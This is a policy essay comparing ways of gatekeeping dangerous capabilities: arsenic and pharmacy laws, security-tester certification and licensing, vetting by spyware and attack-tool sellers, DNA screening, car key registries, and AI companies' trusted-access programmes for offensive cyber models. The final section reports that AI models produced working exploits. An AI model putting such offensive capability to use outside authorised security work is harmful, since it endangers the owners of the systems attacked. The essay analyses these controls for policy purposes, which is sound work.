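The exemptions of December 2017 were narrow but useful. Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017) explains that technology for intrusion software no longer needs a licence if people use it to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who worked on the changes, told CyberScoop that people doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad. A second exemption covers tools limited to installing updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

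The United States finally adopted the controls on hacking tools in an interim rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in October 2021. The rule also created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send these tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The rule took effect in March 2022, and the bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2022) finalised it that May.

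Under ACE, an American company can sell a controlled red-teaming tool to a private bank in France without a licence. It would need a licence to sell it to a Chinese government agency, and usually to a private Chinese company, with exceptions for some users, such as hospitals and insurers. ACE does not cover a sale if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the tool on systems without their owners' permission. Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022), in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*, explain that the final rule added the same restriction to the older exception for encryption products, which sellers might otherwise have used to avoid it.

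The "reason to know" test makes the seller do much of the vetting. A large company can employ lawyers for this, but an independent researcher with one foreign customer probably can't. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), from the law firm DLA Piper, described ACE as highly fact-specific and likely to help with only a narrow set of exports. *Cybersecurity Community Beware*, from the law firm Steptoe, warned of new compliance costs for the security community, even though BIS had said it wanted to restrict only malicious activity.

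It is hard to say what export controls on hacking tools have delayed. They can stop a law-abiding American company from selling to a foreign police force, but that force may find a supplier in a country with weaker rules, and a criminal selling exploits online will not apply for a licence. The controls also exempt published material. A researcher may need a licence to sell an exploit tool privately to a customer abroad, but can generally post the same tool on a public website, where anyone, including that customer, can download it.

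## Professional bodies that control access

Victorian grocers often sold arsenic without asking any questions, even though they met the buyer in person, unlike an export official, who has to judge a buyer in another country. *Free Trade in Poisons*, a journal note of 1847, describes a police superintendent who went in disguise to a village shop and bought twopence worth, enough to kill almost a hundred people. The old woman who kept the shop weighed it on the scales she used for coffee. She told him she never marked such packets "poison" because she could not write and the word would frighten people.

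Britain first tried to make such sales traceable, then restricted them to members of a profession. The computer security industry has since set up its own professional bodies, which examine and discipline penetration testers, the people hired to break into computer systems to find their weaknesses.

### The Arsenic Act of 1851

Until 1851 anyone in Britain could sell any poison to anyone. *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"* (Bartrip, 1992), a study of the first law to change this, lists the legitimate uses of arsenic. Farmers dipped sheep in it, manufacturers coloured wallpaper and toys with it, doctors prescribed it and households used it to kill rats. Arsenic was also lethal in small doses and had no colour, smell or taste.

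Coroners in England and Wales reported 540 deaths by poison in 1837 and 1838, of which 185 involved arsenic. Campaigners for a law constantly quoted these figures, although the coroner for Middlesex had not submitted a return. The campaigners talked mainly about secret murder, but most of the danger came from accidents at home and at work.

Two young professional associations took up the campaign to restrict arsenic sales. The Provincial Medical and Surgical Association, which later became the British Medical Association, wanted to look public-spirited while doctors were quarrelling over their privileges. The Pharmaceutical Society, which Jacob Bell had founded in 1841 to unite chemists and druggists and raise their status, wanted a law defining who could call himself a chemist. Its committee pointed out that without such a law, any grocer barred from selling arsenic could write "Chemist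 and Druggist" over his door and continue selling it.

The Act let anyone go on selling arsenic. Sellers had to record each sale and its purpose in a book, which both parties signed. A buyer the seller did not know had to bring a witness who knew them both. Sellers had to mix quantities under ten pounds with soot or indigo, so that a victim might notice the poison, unless the buyer said this would spoil it for the intended use. Children could not buy it. The two associations had wanted to exclude women as well, but the government dropped that idea after ladies protested. Doctors' prescriptions were exempt. A buyer who lied to the seller risked a fine of up to £20, according to the text in The Gazette.

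Lord Carlisle, who introduced the arsenic bill, deliberately kept the debate short because he feared it would give suggestible people ideas. He also admitted that the bill's main weakness was that it could keep arsenic from the ignorant, but people who knew about poisons would choose another one.

Nobody had the job of enforcing the Act. A druggist in Accrington paid a £5 fine for selling uncoloured arsenic to a minor, but in 1857 the toxicologist Alfred Swaine Taylor said he had never heard of a penalty under the Act, though he thought it had done some good. By the early 1860s he was calling it a dead letter and reporting that village shopkeepers sold white arsenic to anyone with a penny or two. The Act also did not cover trade supplies. In Bradford in 1858, a druggist's assistant mistakenly sold arsenic to a confectioner who wanted plaster of Paris to bulk out peppermints, and 20 people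 died. Bartrip concludes that the Act might as well never have been passed.

### The pharmacists' monopoly

The Pharmacy Act of 1868 named 15 poisons and allowed only registered chemists and doctors to sell them. Johnston, a member of the Pharmaceutical Society's museum staff, calls it in *Anniversary of the Pharmacy Act* the country's first law to restrict poisons to qualified sellers. Every packet had to carry the word "poison" and the seller's name and address. For the more dangerous group, which included arsenic and strychnine, the seller also had to record the sale and know either the buyer or someone who knew the buyer. Opium was in the less dangerous group and needed only the label. The Society set the exams, kept the register and could propose further poisons, subject to the approval of the Privy Council, a body of government advisers.

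Leeson, King and Fegley (2019), in *Regulating quack medicine*, argue that the Act existed to protect pharmacists' incomes. Grocers, drapers and stationers all sold opium and ready-made medicines, and medical knowledge was so poor that customers lost little by buying from them instead of a chemist. The economists' best evidence is that pharmacists opposed bills that would not have given them a monopoly. An 1857 bill would have required locked storage, special bottles and a certificate from a clergyman, doctor or magistrate vouching for the buyer. When the government amended it to license sellers, the Society would have had only one of the six seats on the examining board, and it fought the bill. In 1859, a few months after the Bradford deaths, it opposed another bill that would have required little more than labels and records.

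The pharmacists' behaviour after 1868 is even harder to defend. The Act required the Society to draw up rules for storing and dispensing poisons safely. Its council proposed some in 1869, including separate cupboards and distinctive containers, but the members rejected them. The Privy Council pressed the Society for about three more years without success. In the 1890s the courts ruled that the Act's exemption for "patent medicines" covered only those with an actual patent, which required the maker to reveal the ingredients. Pharmacists then opposed new patent applications, which kept the recipes secret and kept sales of the medicines in their own shops.

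The argument is overstated because pharmacists' expertise was not worthless. Nobody in 1868 could cure cholera, but knowing a fatal dose of opium, or keeping arsenic away from plaster, does not require a theory of disease. The better objection is that the Act at first did little to ensure even this basic competence. Chemists already in business joined the register without taking an exam, so for years registration often showed only that someone had been selling drugs before 1868.

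Unlike the Arsenic Act, this law had an enforcer with a self-interested reason to prosecute. Bartrip notes that unqualified sellers were taking trade from the Society's members, which gave the Society a reason to pursue them. A professional body may thus enforce a law vigorously against outsiders but weakly against its own members, as the pharmacists did within five years.

### Poisoning deaths before and after

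Official tables allow a comparison of poisoning deaths before and after the Pharmacy Act. *Letter to the Registrar General on the Causes of Death in England*, by Farr, the government's chief medical statistician, gives yearly totals up to 1873. Accidental deaths from poison averaged 277 a year from 1863 to 1867 and 252 from 1869 to 1873. Suicides by poison rose from 135 a year to 142. The population grew by nearly 9 per cent between the middle years of the two periods, so the combined death rate fell by about 12 per cent.

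This modest improvement did not last. Watson's *Poisoning Crimes and Forensic Toxicology since the Eighteenth Century* (2020) reports 568 deaths from accidental and suicidal poisoning in 1880, against 381 in 1873. An 1885 journal note, *Poisoning*, gives 599 for 1882 and attributes about two-fifths of them to accident. That would be roughly 240 accidental deaths, about as many as in 1873, so nearly all the increase was in suicides. Opium in its various forms still caused the most accidental deaths, with 85, followed by lead with 78. Many of the lead deaths probably came from work or from water pipes, which a chemist's register could not affect.

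The Acts seem more effective when judged by particular poisons. Arsenic caused only nine of the accidental deaths in the 1885 note. Historians have also found a lasting fall after 1868 in the number of young children killed by opium. *Suicides by opium and its derivatives, in England and Wales, 1850—1950* (1985) found that people used opiates less often for suicide as the law tightened, though the drug laws changed several times over the century it covers.

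Murder was the reason given in the preamble to the *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851*, but the Act's effect on murder is the hardest to judge. Watson disagrees with Bartrip and credits the Act with a significant decline in arsenic poisoning later in the century. In her study of 563 poisoning trials between 1720 and 1914, the number of trials peaked in the 1840s and fell slightly in the 1850s. But chemists had also become much better at detecting arsenic after James Marsh published his test in 1836. Better detection first raises the number of known murders and then, perhaps, deters people from attempting them. France and Belgium saw a similar rise and fall, which suggests that Britain's laws were at most part of the cause. In France, phosphorus poisoning became more common as arsenic poisoning declined.

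These records cannot show whether controls on poison sales prevented deaths. Doctors missed poisonings, coroners reported them unevenly, and nobody knows how many would-be poisoners were deterred by having to sign a book. The starting figure is also uncertain. The coroners' returns imply 270 deaths a year in the late 1830s, while the official estimate soon afterwards was 500 to 600. Depending on which is right, poisoning deaths had either risen by half or fallen by a quarter by the 1860s, before Parliament restricted who could sell poison.

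### How security testers certify one another

In Britain anyone may set up as a penetration tester, just as with locksmiths. The law punishes breaking into a computer without authority but sets no standard of competence for people hired to do it. Customers therefore rely on certification, and three kinds matter most.

CREST, a non-profit body that British testing companies founded in 2006, accredits firms and examines individuals. A firm applying for accreditation submits its procedures for testing, protecting clients' data and vetting staff, and signs a code of conduct. Individuals start with a multiple-choice exam, and at higher levels they attack a practice network within a time limit. CREST suggests about three years' regular experience for its registered tester exam and five for its certified tester exam, and those who pass must requalify every three years.

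A client with a grievance normally complains to the firm first and then to CREST, which can investigate and, in the worst case, expel the firm. An expelled firm loses its accreditation and any contract that requires it, but can go on testing for other clients. This is a much lighter punishment than expulsion from a compulsory guild.

The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs the CHECK scheme, which approves companies to test government systems and other critical networks. A qualified team leader must direct each test, and team members need security clearance, which involves government checks that no private body could make. The centre leaves the profession to judge their competence. It long accepted exam passes from CREST and a few similar bodies, and has more recently moved towards professional titles that the UK Cyber Security Council awards with the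 help of outside assessors.

The OSCP certifies only individuals. OffSec, the American training company that sells it, gives candidates just under 24 hours to break into a set of machines while a supervisor watches by webcam, and another day to write a report. The exam is hard to bluff, and employers around the world recognise it. But OffSec is a course vendor, not an association of practitioners. It can ban cheats and withdraw certificates, but it doesn't supervise holders' conduct at work throughout their careers. The original certificate never expires, though since late 2024 OffSec has issued the OSCP+ alongside it, which lapses after three years. When an AI company such as Anthropic accepts the OSCP as evidence, it learns that the applicant could do the work at the time of the exam.

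Exam material can also leak. In August 2020 someone used the code-sharing site GitHub to post folders of documents that appeared to contain notes on CREST's practical exams. Some carried the name of NCC Group, one of Britain's largest testing companies and a CREST member. NCC Group confirmed that some of its internal training material had leaked. Because CREST passes counted towards CHECK, the leak raised doubts about people testing government networks as well as those working for private clients.

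CREST suspended some exams and opened an investigation. NCC Group remained a member, and the public learned little about what happened to individual candidates. CREST was not necessarily lenient, since training notes do not prove that a particular person cheated. But it was investigating a company that helped fund it, and anyone who thought the result too soft had no regulator to appeal to. OffSec had a similar problem in early 2019, when someone published solutions to OSCP exam machines, but it could replace the machines and did not have to decide whether to discipline a large member.

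### Licences for testing firms in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore requires anyone who sells penetration testing or continuous monitoring of clients' systems to hold a licence. Both services give an outsider deep access to a client's secrets. The licensing rules, part of the 2018 Cybersecurity Act, took effect on 11 April 2022. Anyone who sells either service without a licence can face a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

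The requirements are closer to California's for locksmiths than to CREST's. The Cyber Security Agency, a government body, assesses whether the applicant and its senior officers are "fit and proper", considering matters such as convictions for fraud or dishonesty. A licence lasts two years and costs S$1,000 for a company and S$500 for an individual in business. Licensees must keep records of each job for three years, including who the client was and who did the work. If the agency refuses an application, the applicant can appeal to the minister.

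An early draft of the law would also have licensed individual testers, but the government dropped this after the industry objected during a public consultation. Employees who run the attacks therefore need no licence, and neither do in-house teams. This keeps costs down and avoids a national exam that established testers might use to keep out newcomers, but it also means the state checks a testing company's directors more closely than the employees who run its tests.

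Malaysia's Cyber Security Act came into force on 26 August 2024 and licenses the same two services. Applicants must have no conviction for fraud, dishonesty or moral turpitude and must also meet any conditions that the head of the national cyber agency sets. Licensees must keep their records for at least six years. The maximum penalty for working without a licence is a RM500,000 fine and ten years in prison, which is far harsher than Singapore's.

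Neither country appears to have published an evaluation of whether licensing has reduced crime or improved testing, and no prosecution of an unlicensed tester is widely known. Counting licensees would not help much, because the number mostly reflects how many firms sell the service. The records may be the most useful part of both schemes. If a client later suffers an attack that relied on inside knowledge, investigators can use them to find out who tested the system, just as they could use a poison book to find out who had bought arsenic.

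### The dentists of North Carolina

Singapore and Malaysia kept the decision with government agencies, which avoided a danger that the US Supreme Court examined in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). North Carolina had given the regulation of dentistry to an eight-member state board made up of six practising dentists elected by the state's other dentists, one hygienist and one member of the public.

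Around 2003, non-dentists began whitening teeth in shopping centres and salons for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned any harm to customers. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and in many of them it warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. It also wrote to shopping-centre operators. State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry. The board could have asked a court to decide, but it did not need to because the letters led the whiteners to close.

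The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, charged the board with illegally shutting out competitors. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that federal competition law does not apply to a state acting as a regulator. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it.

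The Court said active supervision requires a state official to review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, and to have the power to veto or change it. The mere possibility of review is not enough, and the supervisor cannot be a competitor in the same market. No North Carolina official supervised the whitening letters in this way.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the board was plainly a state agency and that courts would struggle to decide when practitioners controlled a board. He also warned that states might respond by replacing practitioners with people who knew less about the work. That drawback would be large for hacking, where few outsiders can tell a reckless test from a careful one. But the ruling allows practitioners to stay on a board, as long as someone without a stake in the result checks their decisions.

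The ruling binds only American bodies and concerns immunity from competition law, so it does not make every decision by a practitioner board illegal. It still gives a good test for any plan to let security testers decide who may use dangerous tools. The Privy Council would have failed that test in 1870, because it could block the Pharmaceutical Society's rules but could not make the Society adopt any.

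### What a profession can check

Professional bodies are good at judging competence. An experienced tester can watch a candidate break into a practice network and say with some confidence whether that person knows the work. Professional bodies can also judge past conduct, if someone complains and the body is willing to act. Both matter for safety, because a clumsy tester can accidentally bring down a hospital's network.

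But their tests, like locksmiths' exams, can't reveal intent. Watson names three of the most notorious poisoners of the period, William Palmer, George Lamson and H. H. Crippen. All three were medical men, and their training helped them choose poisons they thought nobody would detect. In December 2025 two American security professionals pleaded guilty to extorting companies with ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. One had managed responses to cyberattacks and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims.

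A certificate doesn't protect against a stolen account either. Someone who steals a certified tester's password appears to a software company as the tester, with the same qualifications and clean record. The witness rule of 1851 at least put someone in the shop who could recognize the buyer. A professional body will probably learn of the theft only after the damage, if at all. A company that hosts the software has a better chance of noticing if the account suddenly attacks a dozen strangers.

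## Sellers who vetted their own customers before AI

Certifying bodies such as CREST judge whether a tester is competent. A company that sells attack tools must decide whether to supply a particular customer, and it usually loses money by refusing. Makers of attack software, spyware, synthetic DNA and cars made such decisions years before AI companies began vetting their users.

### Kraakman's conditions

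Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise private parties who could disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant, for example, can stop some frauds by declining to sign the accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for such penalties. First, the misconduct must be serious, and any practical penalty on the wrongdoers must be too weak to deter it. Second, private gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to prevent it. Third, gatekeepers must be able and willing to stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else the wrongdoers could buy from. Fourth, the law must be able to make gatekeepers look for misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted it as a drawback that innocent people's dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or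 more difficult.

Kraakman distinguished several roles for gatekeepers. A bouncer turns people away at the door after a simple check, while a chaperone has a long relationship with a client and can notice when the client's behaviour changes. A chaperone can catch much more, but only if it can see what the client is doing.

Kraakman had mainly lawyers and accountants in mind. Laidlaw (2010) writes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they can prevent. A company that sells a dangerous product does benefit, because it also earns money from sales to criminals. Its willingness to stop misconduct is at least as doubtful as its ability to do so.

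### Cobalt Strike and its pirated copies

Cobalt Strike is a program that imitates what an intruder does after breaking into a network. Red teams use it to test whether a client's defenders would notice. The American security company Fortra, which bought the product in 2020, sells it for thousands of dollars per user a year and checks buyers before giving them a copy. *Fortra Health and IAC join forces*, a blog post by another firm, Propelex, calls this vetting stringent, but outsiders have no refusal figures to judge it by.

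Criminals mostly avoided the vetting by using copies with the licence check removed. In 2022 Google researchers found such copies of 34 different releases, going back to the product's first year. They were usually at least one version behind the current one, which made little difference to ransomware gangs. In 2021 attackers used a pirated copy against Ireland's public health service and, according to Microsoft, took over more than 80 per cent of its computer system. Microsoft also reported that hackers had used pirated copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

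In spring 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, which health organisations use to share warnings about attacks, went to a federal court in New York. CircleID's *Microsoft, Fortra, and Health-ISAC Take Legal Action* (2023) reported that they relied on copyright law and the software's licence terms. This was a clever choice because anyone running a pirated copy had infringed the copyright, whether or not the companies could prove a ransomware attack. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes the operation as larger and more complex than the company's earlier ones, which had disrupted one family of malware at a time.

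The partners seized more than 200 internet domains, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and automated much of the work of finding pirated copies and notifying the companies that hosted them. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus, a week of police action in which participants reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. The providers took down 593 of them.

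The number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use fell by 80 per cent in the two years to March 2025, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Once the partners had detected a server running one, it stayed online for less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign* traces the 80 per cent figure to a blog post by two Fortra employees. Fortra can probably count these copies better than anyone else, but it has a product to defend, and its count excludes copies that nobody detected. Some criminals had already moved to other attack tools, including Sliver, which anyone can download free, so attacks did not necessarily fall by the same amount.

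Fortra met Kraakman's test of willingness better than most sellers would. It earned nothing from pirated copies, and every ransomware story that mentioned Cobalt Strike hurt its reputation. But it could not reliably prevent misuse. The program runs on the customer's own computers, so Fortra could act only as a bouncer, screening buyers before the sale, and that did little once copies were circulating outside its control.

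### Spyware for governments

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments software that secretly took control of phones and computers. In its published customer policy, the company promised not to sell to governments blacklisted by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations or NATO. It also said an outside panel reviewed potential sales, and that it would withdraw support from customers who abused the product.

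In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's files, including an invoice for €480,000 to the intelligence service of Sudan, a country under a UN arms embargo. The company had told UN investigators that it had no current business there. Its emails about Ethiopia are more revealing because they show how it applied its policy. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had reported that the company's software was being used against Ethiopian journalists living in the United States. The company questioned its Ethiopian customer and suspended the account, and then its staff began discussing a new contract.

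Vetting customers does little to prevent misuse if someone can steal the seller's stock. The leak contained details of flaws in Adobe Flash, then a very common browser add-on, that Adobe had not yet fixed. Criminals were exploiting one of them within days.

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. NSO says it sells only to vetted government agencies, for use against terrorists and serious criminals. In a 2021 report, it said it had turned down more than $300 million in possible sales over human rights concerns and had cut off five customers since 2016. According to court documents unsealed in 2024, it had cut off ten customers for abuse. If these figures are right, NSO's vetting was at least partly real.

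NSO Group's vetting still let through customers who spied on journalists, human rights activists and dissidents, all listed among the targets of a 2019 campaign in Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* that someone used NSO's Pegasus spyware at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021 against staff of El Faro, an independent news outlet in El Salvador. The attacks became more frequent just before the outlet published major investigations.

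NSO had long maintained that its customers operated Pegasus and that it could not see whom they targeted. Documents unsealed in 2024 undermined this defence. According to WhatsApp's account of the evidence, customers only entered a phone number, and NSO's system handled every other step. If so, NSO could have supervised its customers, at least by checking who owned a sample of the numbers.

Kraakman's first two conditions fit this trade well. Penalties hardly deter a government that spies on its own critics, and a spyware company has a strong reason to keep a government as a customer. The third is hard to satisfy because a government that NSO refuses can try another supplier. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 companies, investors and other entities in 42 countries connected to the spyware trade. Both companies also exported under government licences, though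 Karpf, in *The Business of Containment*, dismisses NSO's as "paper shields".

### The WhatsApp judgment

The most successful outside challenge to NSO's account of itself came from another company, WhatsApp, which sued in October 2019 after finding that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to about 1,400 users. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for. An appeals court rejected this in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023.

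Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in late 2024 that NSO was liable, and a jury awarded damages in 2025. In October 2025, Hamilton cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, nine times the compensatory damages, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The final judgment was $4,447,190 (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025), or about $3,200 for each person targeted. An NSO executive had testified that European customers paid a standard price of $7 million to spy on 15 phones at a time, so a single contract could have covered the whole judgment.

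The injunction that Hamilton issued with the reduced award threatened NSO far more than the award itself. It permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, which the company had told the court could "force NSO out of business", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. In December 2025, Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) reports that NSO is contesting liability, the injunction and the damages. NSO was still filing arguments in August 2026, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

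Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt after one of its investigators found 23 new accounts with technical signs it associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain exactly how he had found them, because spyware makers could use the explanation to hide. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October Hamilton ruled that the evidence was not clear and convincing, and that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding detail. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for fear of exposing security information.

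The ruling is defensible, because a court can't punish a company on evidence it has no way to test. But the outsiders best able to catch a spyware seller must now choose between proving one violation and protecting the method they would use to detect the next one.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring some order to the trade in commercial hacking tools. In 2025 it produced a voluntary code for governments, which 27 countries have signed. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, endorsed the first guidelines for companies on 11 November 2026, after a conference attended by representatives of 43 countries.

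Under the guidelines, companies that make, sell or finance these tools should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards and monitor for abuse. They should stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, notes that there is no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. Governments, which buy the tools and license their export, are supposed to press companies to comply. For governments that support the 2025 code, Brockmann (2026) gives advice on export licensing in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*.

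*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that human rights groups wanted more than the guidelines. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, told Starks that they had asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a seller disable a tool after delivery. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wanted governments to notify victims and replace voluntary guidance with enforceable law. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, thought the process had momentum but said there is no clear way to track what countries are doing.

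Governments are awkward enforcers because they are also customers. Martin reports that some participants in 2025 accused Britain and France of restricting other states' access to hacking tools while promoting their own spyware industries. Still, if the 14 governments refused to buy from any company that ignored the guidelines, that company would lose some of the richest customers in the market. According to Lawfare, governments probably can't do much to shape the open market without driving part of it underground.

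### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, mostly for medical and biological research, but some sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In 2009 several of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check both the sequence and the customer before filling an order. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity.

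Screening costs a supplier money. Software flags some harmless orders, and a trained biologist then has to review them while the customer waits. A supplier outside the consortium can skip screening and deliver sooner. This is a clear example of Kraakman's missing private incentive, because the supplier bears the whole cost of screening and the rest of the world gets nearly all the benefit. Punishing the wrongdoer is also a poor substitute for screening when the harm could be an epidemic.

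In 2024, with the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested the screening by ordering from 38 suppliers. Of these, 36 shipped material that effective screening should have stopped. Nobody could have caused an outbreak with the deliveries alone, so the test measured how well the screening worked, not the danger to the public. It was still a very bad result for a system governments had relied on for 15 years.

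Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. That December the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory across the EU. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill directing the US Commerce Department to require it. At the time, suppliers in the US and Europe still decided for themselves whether and how to check most private orders.

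### Who may have the codes to a car

A modern car will not start unless its immobiliser, an electronic lock on the engine, recognises the key. A locksmith replacing a lost key needs the code for cutting the new one and the data for pairing it with the car. The manufacturer holds both, and a thief could use them to steal the car.

In the United States, carmakers release this information through a registry run by the National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF), a non-profit involving both manufacturers and independent repairers. To join, a locksmith must pass a criminal background check and show proof of insurance, along with a state licence where the state requires one. For each job, the locksmith must check the customer's identity and right to the car and keep a signed record. Massachusetts's right-to-repair law lets manufacturers leave immobiliser data out of their ordinary repair information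 if they supply it through NASTF's system.

The European Union's scheme, known as SERMI after the security-related repair and maintenance information it covers, gives the manufacturer less say in who is approved. A national accreditation body approves independent inspection firms, which check the repair business and the criminal records of the employees who will use the data, and can visit the workshop. A separate trust centre then issues each approved employee with a digital certificate. Manufacturers must accept a valid certificate, even if they have doubts about the holder. Member states have introduced the scheme at different times, and small garages have to pay for approval, so it is slower and more cumbersome than a single national registry.

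Independent repairers had good reason to want carmakers out of the decision. They compete with the carmakers' franchised dealers, and an owner whose local garage can't get a code will probably go to a dealer. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled for two repair companies, A.T.U. and Carglass, against Fiat Chrysler's Italian company, which had made independent repairers register with it, connect to its server and pay before they could use certain diagnostic functions. The company defended these conditions as protection against hackers, but the court held that a carmaker could not add conditions that EU law did not contain.

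Dealers were not obviously safer than independents. In 2017 American prosecutors charged members of a motorcycle gang based in Tijuana over the theft of about 150 Jeeps around San Diego. The thieves had used key codes from a protected database. Investigators traced nearly all the requests for duplicate keys for a sample of the stolen cars to one dealership in Mexico. The database's records had not prevented the thefts, but they helped the police solve them.

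No published study appears to isolate the effect of either registry on theft. By Kraakman's standards, the schemes look weakest on market alternatives, because car thieves have other methods, including devices that relay the signal from a key inside the owner's house. The schemes do well on cost, because the locksmith is already dealing with the customer in person and can check a driving licence and the car's papers in a few minutes.

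### What a refusal costs the seller

Refusing a doubtful customer cost Fortra the sale of one fairly cheap licence and cost NSO millions of dollars. A carmaker could make money by refusing, because the car's owner might then go to a dealer. Fortra and NSO therefore had a reason to admit too many people, much stronger in NSO's case, while the carmaker had a reason to exclude too many. Letting the seller decide who qualifies is risky in both cases, but the remedies differ. A spyware company needs someone who can forbid a sale, whereas a carmaker needs someone who can order it to supply a qualified applicant, as SERMI does.

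Refusing a customer costs a seller less when its rivals have to follow the same standard. The gene-synthesis consortium's standard could not bind suppliers outside the consortium, and the 2024 test suggests that having a protocol did not ensure good screening. SERMI is the only one of these schemes that clearly includes inspection by firms that neither sell the product nor represent its sellers. Elsewhere, the failures became public because of a hacker, a lawsuit, a covert test and a police investigation. NSO's own report gave totals for the customers it had refused or cut off but did not name them, so nobody could check whether it had cut off the right ones.

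Liability could give sellers a stronger reason to be careful. However, *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that penalising gatekeepers makes sense only where it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than punishing the wrongdoers alone, which is hard to show. That objection is weaker for spyware, because the wrongdoers are often governments that no foreign court will punish. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Shapira (2024) wants courts to rethink a doctrine that blocks claims against gatekeepers by companies that shared in the wrongdoing. Van Loo (2020) studied firms that regulators require to police other businesses, and warns in *The New Gatekeepers* that a badly designed duty of this kind creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

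Even where liability exists, it helps only victims who can get into court. WhatsApp had evidence from its own servers, Meta's money and a contract that NSO had broken. The El Faro journalists were more seriously harmed, and they wanted a court to make NSO name the client who had ordered the spying. On 30 September 2026, almost four years after they first sued, a federal judge in California dismissed their case because they had not shown that it belonged there. Their lawyers plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

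## How AI companies decide who gets offensive capability

AI companies run their strongest models on their own or their cloud partners' computers, so unlike Fortra, they can monitor users as well as vet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now have trusted access programmes, which give vetted users models with fewer blocks on security work.

### What the companies hold back

Offensive AI capability grew quickly in 2026. In a July study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced working exploits for 166 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers. In November, GPT-6 Cyber used the same research set-up to produce working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 flaws it had reproduced, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*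 that 588 of those 948 flaws were previously unknown. The model also found 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

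An outside test of GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model behind GPT-6 Cyber, was slightly more reassuring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. However, most organisations are not fully hardened, and the specialised version may do better.

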